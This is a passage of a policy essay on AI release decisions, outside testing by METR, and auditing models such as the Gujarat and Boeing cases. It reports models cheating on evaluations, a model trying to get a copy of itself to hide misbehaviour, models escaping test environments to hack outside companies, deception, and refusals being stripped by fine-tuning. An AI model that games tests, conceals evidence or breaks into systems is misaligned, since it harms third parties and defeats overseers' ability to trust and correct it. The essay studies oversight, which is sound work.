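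If version 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1, it may also have needed protective measures to get below "high risk". Such measures do not reliably hold once the weights are released, so what matters most is how dangerous the model is without them. In the announcement, Meta described how strong the safeguards were but did not mention testing a version without them. The promised report may resolve this, but Meta had scheduled it for after the release, too late for anyone to withhold the weights in response.

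Meta does not release the weights of all its models. In September, it had not yet decided whether to release those of its next model, Muse Spark 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### What the decisions have in common

The table compares the three releases.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI, after a review by its own Safety Advisory Group | Thinking Machines | Meta |
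| Threshold | Below "High" after worst-case fine-tuning, and no significant advance over open models in biology | No material risk beyond existing open models | Release thresholds in Meta's own framework |
| Tests without safeguards | Yes, with extra training in biology and hacking | Yes, with refusals trained away | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Benefits | Described in general terms | Described in general terms | Described in general terms |
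| Published with the decision | Methods, scores and reasons for declining urgent advice | Kinds of test and conclusions | Model card, with a full report to follow |

None of the three companies published a comparison of the expected benefits and harms. The benefits they describe are reasons to publish open models in general. OpenAI mentions cheap and private medical advice in poorer countries, Thinking Machines wants more people to be able to shape AI, and Zuckerberg wants everyone to have access to very powerful AI. The companies did not estimate how much good a particular model would do and weigh it against the harm, as the FDA does for a drug.

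Leaving out the benefits is harmless if the added risk is close to zero, because almost any benefit would outweigh it. The omission matters more near a threshold. A developer would release a model just below the line even if it offers little that free models don't, and withhold one just above it even if it could speed up medical research. Leaving out the benefits also makes the decision depend more on the claim that the added risk is negligible, the claim outsiders find hardest to check.

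Other developers have explained less. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have judged the releases safe, but the public has to trust that judgment. Google, Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot also publish weights, and there is no shared standard for which threshold these companies should use or whether they should count benefits.

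In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the non-profit research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that most existing evaluations were designed for closed models and missed risks specific to open ones. They proposed four evaluation practices for open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

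A model family that meets none of the criteria may still be safe, because many open models are too weak to help with a serious attack and some developers may have run tests that they never described. But the review shows that the care OpenAI took over gpt-oss was unusual. Cost is probably one reason. Casper and colleagues point out that tests involving fine-tuning take a lot of computing power, and OpenAI's tests assumed an attacker with a budget that many developers would struggle to match.

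### How each release raises the baseline

When developers assess a new model by comparing it with existing ones, small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Suppose a test measures how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, and a score of 60 would be enough for many novices to succeed. The best open model scores 40. If each developer considers an increase of up to 4 points over the best open model immaterial, five releases could raise the best score to 60.

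Suppose one developer releases an open model that scores 44. The next developer compares its own model, which scores 48, with that one and releases it. After five releases, the best open model scores 60, although no developer has added more than 4 points. A rule fixed in advance, such as a ban on open models that score above 55, would have stopped the fourth release.

Wallace and colleagues warn that the uncertainty on some of their tests was several percentage points, so a real 4-point increase in score could look like no increase. SecureBio measured a gap of about that size between gpt-oss and the DeepSeek model.

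The baseline also depends on the least careful developer. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models that their developers had released for their own reasons. If one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, every later developer can truthfully report that a similar model adds little risk. This makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because one mistaken release gives others a reason to follow. Developers cannot lower the baseline afterwards, because nobody can recall open weights.

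Even so, each developer in the example may be right that its own release adds little, but no one decides whether the total increase from 40 to 60 is acceptable.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small increases in risk does not make open models dangerous. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, which had to stay below its High threshold whatever other models could do. A fixed threshold is the obvious remedy, but it works only if the developer doesn't move it, and outsiders cannot check that while the threshold is secret. Other developers would also have to adopt similar thresholds, since OpenAI's does not stop them from publishing models above it.

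Thinking Machines relied more heavily on the comparison with existing models. It argues that the danger of a given ability changes over time. Defenders who have early access to strong models can find and repair weaknesses, so weights that are too dangerous to publish today may be safe to publish later. On this view, a rising baseline does little harm as long as defences improve equally fast. That is plausible for software, where a company can install a fix in a day, but less so for biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that it does not yet know how to measure whether society is ready.

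Other companies reply that closed models are dangerous too. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while a large community can examine open models and improve their safeguards. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models, so it has a financial interest in the question. Its point about research is still sound, because much of what scientists know about how easily a model's refusals can be removed comes from experiments on open weights. Zuckerberg goes further in *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that safety depends on a balance of power and that leaving the strongest AI to a few institutions is itself a serious danger.

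These arguments support having open models, but they give little reason to let each developer judge its own models, because an independent reviewer could accept all of the arguments and still want to see the tests before a release.

### The case for letting developers decide

The best argument for self-assessment is that the developer knows most about the model. OpenAI knew what was in gpt-oss's training data, and it tested the model by using its best internal training methods to make it as dangerous as it could. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review its methods because few organisations besides the major AI companies could have run the experiments themselves. Self-assessment may well have tested gpt-oss more harshly than a government laboratory with weaker methods, which might have drawn out less of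 the model's capability and wrongly concluded that it was safer.

But this is a stronger argument for letting the developer produce the evidence, as drug companies do, than for letting it decide what the evidence means.

A developer's safety tests are also harder to trust than a drug company's trials. A small or careless trial usually hurts a drug's chances of approval, because the company has to show that the drug works. An AI developer has to show that its model can't do something dangerous, so if it fine-tunes the model half-heartedly, it will find less danger and have a better case for release. If the developer then publishes only its conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was weak. OpenAI appears to have tried hard, and its published methods let others judge the effort.

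Letting developers decide is also faster. OpenAI released gpt-oss a little over three weeks after postponing it, and in that time added newly released models to its comparison. SecureBio's outside analysis was already out of date by then, because it had used DeepSeek's model as the strongest open competitor. By the end of a review as long as the FDA's usual ten months, hardly anyone would still use the models in the comparison. Delay also hurts people who would benefit from the model, and a developer whose competitors do not wait.

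However, speed matters less when a mistake can't be undone. OpenAI evidently agreed when it postponed the launch, and it lost little by waiting three weeks.

Developers have also held models back when no law required it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

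This is good evidence that an internal review can stop a valuable product. OpenAI had a release date and strong competitors, and it still decided against release. But a model that deceives its users would have damaged OpenAI's business, so both the company and the public had an interest in stopping it. Their interests are more likely to conflict over open weights, because someone who misuses the model may harm people who have no dealings with the developer.

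GPT-6.1 Astra was also much easier to hold back than a model OpenAI had promised to publish openly would have been. The company could correct the faults and sell a later version, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). With open weights, internal reviewers have to make the right decision before release, and the companies that most need to withhold a model may be those that have tested least.

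## What outsiders can check of a developer's safety evidence

When FDA statisticians doubt a drug company's result, they can redo the analysis from individual patient records. People outside an AI company rarely have comparable access before a release. They see what the developer chooses to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement. METR, the non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, publishes the terms it works under, so its reports from 2025 and 2026 are good evidence of what a well-connected outsider can find out.

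### What testers receive

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI provided the final version and another without the usual safeguards. METR used both through an API, so the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also shared the model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while working through a problem), answers to a questionnaire, and a guide to setting up the software through which the model uses tools.

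METR called the evaluation "an excellent step forward". Testing the final version matters because a developer may keep training a model until shortly before release, and results from an earlier version may no longer hold. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it gave outside testers early versions. Access to the raw chain of thought also helps because it may show that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

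METR's list did not include the weights or the training data. Without the weights, a tester cannot freely retrain the model as an attacker might. Without the training data, a tester cannot easily tell whether the model was trained on similar questions, which can make a large difference to its score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A developer could get a similarly misleading result on a safety test by training its model to refuse prompts like the ones in the test.

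Testers also need time, and they have little of it before a release. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, according to Sato, a METR employee, and OpenAI released the model six days later. Deeper reviews take longer. METR began reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final version of its review on 27 April. By then, people had been using the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, for months.

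### A survey of 16 employees

METR ran its own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. In other cases the developer chooses the tests and outsiders can only comment on them, as with gpt-oss and Anthropic's February risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

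The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49%.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them again and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short of it.

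METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence did not show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports of such automation during months of public use. Its access to Anthropic's staff was valuable because readers of the published report could not have discovered the missing answer. But some of the evidence that persuaded METR came only after release, which would have been too late for an open-weight model.

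### What testers may publish

The table compares the terms of those two evaluations with those of three others: METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*; Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later Anthropic report; and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

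| METR's work | What METR saw | What the developer could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February risk report, on automated research | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | Black out sensitive passages or veto the whole review |
| Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's best internal models, their raw chains of thought, and details of how staff used and monitored them | Withhold non-public details, or leave the project silently |
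| GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought | Block anything that depended on non-public information |
| Anthropic's August risk report, on models acting against their developer's intentions | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Black out passages or veto the whole review |
| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Black out non-public information, though METR could tell readers it had done so |

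The companies mostly used these powers sparingly. Anthropic redacted nothing in the two reviews it could have vetoed, and OpenAI's lawyers and press staff changed none of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR still warned readers not to treat that evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on confidential information. Readers also see only the reviews that companies allowed to be published. Any company could leave the four-company project without a public explanation, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did.

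In the November assessment, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised the finding as AI possibly doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy if faster progress is dangerous, but it is also a commercial one. Readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

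Something similar happened on a smaller scale with GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Sato listed details of that checklist among the material METR removed before publication, but said none of the removals affected METR's conclusions.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a drug

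Even with full access, a reviewer would find a model harder to assess than a drug. Drug trials measure outcomes that people broadly agree on, such as deaths or heart attacks, and the FDA can discuss the choice of outcomes with the sponsor in advance. AI has few such outcomes. One of the best-known measures is METR's "time horizon", which is how long people need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

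When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, as it usually does, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged the model's abilities partly from the general trend in AI and from other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

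People can also agree about how dangerous a model is but disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold is hard for an outside reviewer to enforce when people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

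Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A computer can check whether a program works, but not whether a research idea is good. METR therefore had models design new evaluations and asked its own researchers to score them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Other experts might have scored them differently.

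Results also depend on the tester's skill, because a model, unlike a pill in a drug trial, may do much better with well-designed tools and instructions. This is presumably why OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide. METR believes that the wording of the task affects even how often a model cheats.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's evidence on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and thought such recognition might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It later observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI reported incidents in which that model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

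METR nevertheless found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Fewer side effects in a well-run drug trial are simply good news, but METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether a model with cleaner results is safer or better at hiding problems.

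### Private scores and late disclosure

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies do this. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested there between January and March 2025, before it released its open-weight Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. The Arena's organisers did not require companies to publish every score, and did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

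To see how much this could help, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Still, a company that could hide the lower score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. With 27 identical entries and a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. A company with genuinely different versions could gain more, since two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

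Several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but other researchers could repeat the experiment. The Arena measures which answers people prefer, not which models are safe. If a developer chose among safety test results in the same way, it would keep the version or run that looked least dangerous. Singh and colleagues recommend banning the withdrawal of scores and letting each company test at most perhaps three private versions at a time. Medical journals adopted a similar remedy for unpublished drug trials by requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

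Outsiders may also learn of a problem only after a model is on sale. Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available through its API on 9 July 2026. On 5 August it disclosed that the model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) after the news site The Information first reported it (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

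Irregular, a testing company that worked for Meta, accidentally left the model with internet access. The model exploited a security flaw in an outside company's systems and altered them. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to Gizmodo. According to IT-Online, Irregular described a basic configuration error rather than a sophisticated escape. In these statements, the companies explained how the model got online but not why it attacked a company that had no part in the test.

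Customers could therefore use the model for almost four weeks before they could learn about the attack. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) still had to ask when the company had detected the breach, when it had told the victim and whether it had informed any federal agency. If Meta knew before 9 July, it released the model without telling customers about the attack. If it found out only in August, its monitoring had missed an attack by its own model for weeks.

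Meta was not alone in this. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Fortune reported that Anthropic then started its own review and found that Claude models had hacked three organisations during internal evaluations. Until that review found the attacks, Anthropic could not have told a regulator about them, even if the law had required it to. A duty to disclose incidents is therefore of limited use unless developers must also look for them.

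### The 2023 White House commitments

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders probe their models for dangers, protect unreleased weights from theft and report publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point whenever its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

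| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was just over half. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

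A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. It may have protected its weights well without saying so, and too much detail about security could help a thief. Two researchers scored each answer separately and at first agreed on only about three-quarters of them, largely because the commitments were vague. The scores are also nearly two years out of date, so they are a poor guide to which company is most careful now. They are better evidence of a flaw in the commitments, which gave the public no way to find out whether companies had kept them.

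### Checking open weights after release

Many of these obstacles disappear once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model as often as they like, retrain it and publish the results without the developer's approval. In 2025 METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Developers usually still keep the training data secret, but they can no longer hide a bad result by withholding access.

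Some of these checks are simple. MacCarthy describes one by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit. Yoon took a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards someone had removed and asked it how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone, but not that its instructions would have worked.

Outsiders get their best access to an open-weight model just after its release, when it is too late for their warnings to influence the decision and the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

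Developers also have less reason to keep the weights from testers when they plan to publish them soon, because a competitor who obtained them would gain only a few weeks. The main danger of early access is that the weights could leak before anyone had decided the model was safe, but a developer could reduce this risk by having testers work on its own premises.

### Who gains from a favourable assessment

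If a safety finding delays a release, an AI company can lose sales to competitors, and employees who own shares can lose money. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, so a bad safety finding could now directly affect its market price. This gives the people who run the tests, as well as executives, a financial interest in the result.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for three years, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that about 100 million people saw his posts. He left two months before his stock options would have vested, citing safety and the pressure of competition (Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the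 company had no plan yet (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Coxon gave up money to resign, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as self-interested. He could still be mistaken about risk, though, and his resignation does not prove that a particular test result was wrong. Hubinger's reply shows that an Anthropic employee can publicly agree with a severe critic of the company.

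Outside testers also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, but never makes payment depend on the result. METR accepts no payment, but it accepts access to models and free use of them, and it depends on good relations with the companies. In the four-company project, METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

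METR stands by its conclusions, and its criticism of Anthropic's survey shows that it will publish unwelcome findings. But customers and officials would want to know which company is most careful, and METR avoids such comparisons. A tester who offends a developer may also lose access to its next model. FDA reviewers don't have this worry, because a company has to send them its data if it wants to sell its next drug.

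## Auditors hired to check developers

METR can test a new model only if the developer lets it. A government could strengthen such testers' position by requiring every developer to hire a private auditor to check its safety claims, much as listed companies must hire accountants to check their books. The developer would still decide whether to release the model. The audit's usefulness depends heavily on what the auditors examine and on who chooses and pays them.

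### Testing, auditing and certifying

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every model's knowledge of biological weapons and to withhold the weights of any model that scores above 60. A tester puts its own questions to the model and reports the score. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer ran the test it promised and respected the limit. A certifier compares the model, or the developer's procedures, with a standard the developer did not write.

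The developer has the most control over a compliance audit, because it wrote the rules. If it raised the maximum score it allows from 60 to 90, a model that scored 80 would pass without being any safer. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds a related weakness in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks, but the auditor would not check whether their public safety reports were complete or their redactions were justified.

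Compliance audits can still catch serious failures, and they need less scientific expertise. An auditor who knew no virology could have noticed in 2019 that EcoHealth's progress report to NIH was missing.

Certification exists for some AI products. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and a company called AIUC offer a joint check of AI agents that combines a review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. Repeated tests are less useful for open weights, because a developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Certifiers also have no agreed standard for when weights are safe to publish.

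### The Gujarat experiment

Many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire environmental auditors since 1996, when the state's High Court set up the scheme. Each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could order the factory to close.

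The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test whether a different arrangement would make the reports more honest. They published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 factories, they randomly chose 233 to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

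- Factories no longer chose their auditors, who were instead assigned at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

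Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, whereas honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of it. Factories often paid auditors less than proper measurements would have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken any.

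Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful at the factories under the new ones, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones cannot explain the improvement.

A separate survey at the end found that factories under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This modest drop came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the board kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

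Duflo and her co-authors made all four changes together, so their main results do not show how much each one mattered. If auditors had been chosen at random but nobody had repeated their measurements, for example, they might have skipped taking them. Truthful reports reduced pollution only because the board could punish the factories. An AI auditor's report might have less effect if it went to a developer that was free to ignore it.

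The method does not transfer perfectly to AI, because competent testers can disagree about how dangerous a model is, while engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. But a second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model, which would at least expose an auditor who had invented results or barely tried.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

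Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines may fly it, a requirement formally as strict as the FDA's, but it let Boeing employees do much of the checking for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The employees represented the FAA when they judged whether a design met the rules, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

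The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported on the certification in October 2019. It found that separate groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see how the whole system worked. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but had not updated all the safety documents. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the employees doing the FAA's work.

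The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

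Another official inquiry, by a committee the transportation secretary appointed, was more favorable to delegation. It concluded in January 2020 that the system was generally sound and should be improved rather than abolished. Flying had become far safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on it. Congress kept the system, but in December 2020 it gave the FAA more say over which company employees may act on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

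Boeing's checkers were less independent than the auditors in Gujarat because they worked for the company they were checking. An AI developer's internal safety team also works for the company it checks. But an outside auditor's report could go out of date, as the MCAS documents did, if the developer kept training the model after the audit.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

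1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

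The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have convened the board committee.

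The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The auditor may start work up to a month before the standards exist. The White House described them as "minimum internal standards" in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will therefore mostly do compliance audits, unless the companies adopt an outside standard.

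Each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Desai points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the work, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could even assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points out. None of the four layers gives auditors a right to see particular evidence, and their reports go to the board committee, with no duty to publish them.

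Anthropic has done better than the accord requires in some respects. In October it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better for readers than those of METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public.

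The table compares these arrangements.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House Accord | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | The developer | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer, unless the auditor declines payment | METR accepts no payment, only access |
| Who repeats the work | Usually nobody | Independent engineers, for a fifth of measurements | Not specified | Nobody routinely |
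| Who sees the findings | The pollution board | The pollution board | The developer's board committee | The public, apart from redactions |
| Who can act on them | The pollution board | The pollution board | The developer | Anthropic |

Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but the two have partnered since December 2025 to sell AI services to businesses. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed in September, sets stricter conditions. An evaluator should keep full editorial control, accept no reward that depends on its findings and have no other significant business with the developer,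 a condition Accenture would have trouble meeting.

The four layers do not mention open weights. They apply to companies that train and deploy frontier (the most advanced) models, and publishing a model's weights presumably counts as deploying it. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia publish weights, but a company could argue that a given open model is not advanced enough to count. The accord also calls for auditors to check whether controls work, but few controls still work once the weights are public, so a useful audit would test the model without them before release. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Mistral, Amazon and Thinking Machines, which also publish weights, did not sign.

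### Licensed verifiers that compete for customers

Some reformers want the government to license the auditors. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out a version of the idea in 2019 in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set the required result, for example that a model must not help a novice make a biological weapon. Private firms, now often called independent verification organisations, would compete to find the best way to test whether models meet that requirement. Each developer would choose and pay a licensed verifier, and the government would revoke the licence of any verifier that did poor work.

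Speed is a large part of the appeal, because a verifier could change its tests within days of learning about a new danger, whereas an American agency must usually publish a draft, invite comments and explain its reasons before changing a binding rule. Verifiers could also pay specialists more than the civil service does. A developer with an incompetent or needlessly cautious verifier could switch to another, which drug companies could not do when a single FDA official was holding up heart medicines.

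Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this design. He argues that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". *What They're Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, includes his comments among endorsements of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require audits of the largest developers.

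But a developer that can change verifiers can also leave a good one for a more lenient one. Suppose each of five verifiers has an independent 16% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. A developer that can try them one after another has a 58% chance of getting the model passed. If the government instead picks one verifier at random and that verifier's decision is final, the chance is 16%. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, with the most lenient verifier in place of the most optimistic developer. Requiring developers to disclose every failed attempt would also help.

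In the example, verifiers make only honest mistakes, but competition for customers could make them more lenient. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones, which is consistent with the low fees in Gujarat. The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few customers. Khan counts roughly five leading American developers. If five verifiers had one client each, a verifier that failed its client's model could lose its whole income. Khan suggests that with so few companies to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent.

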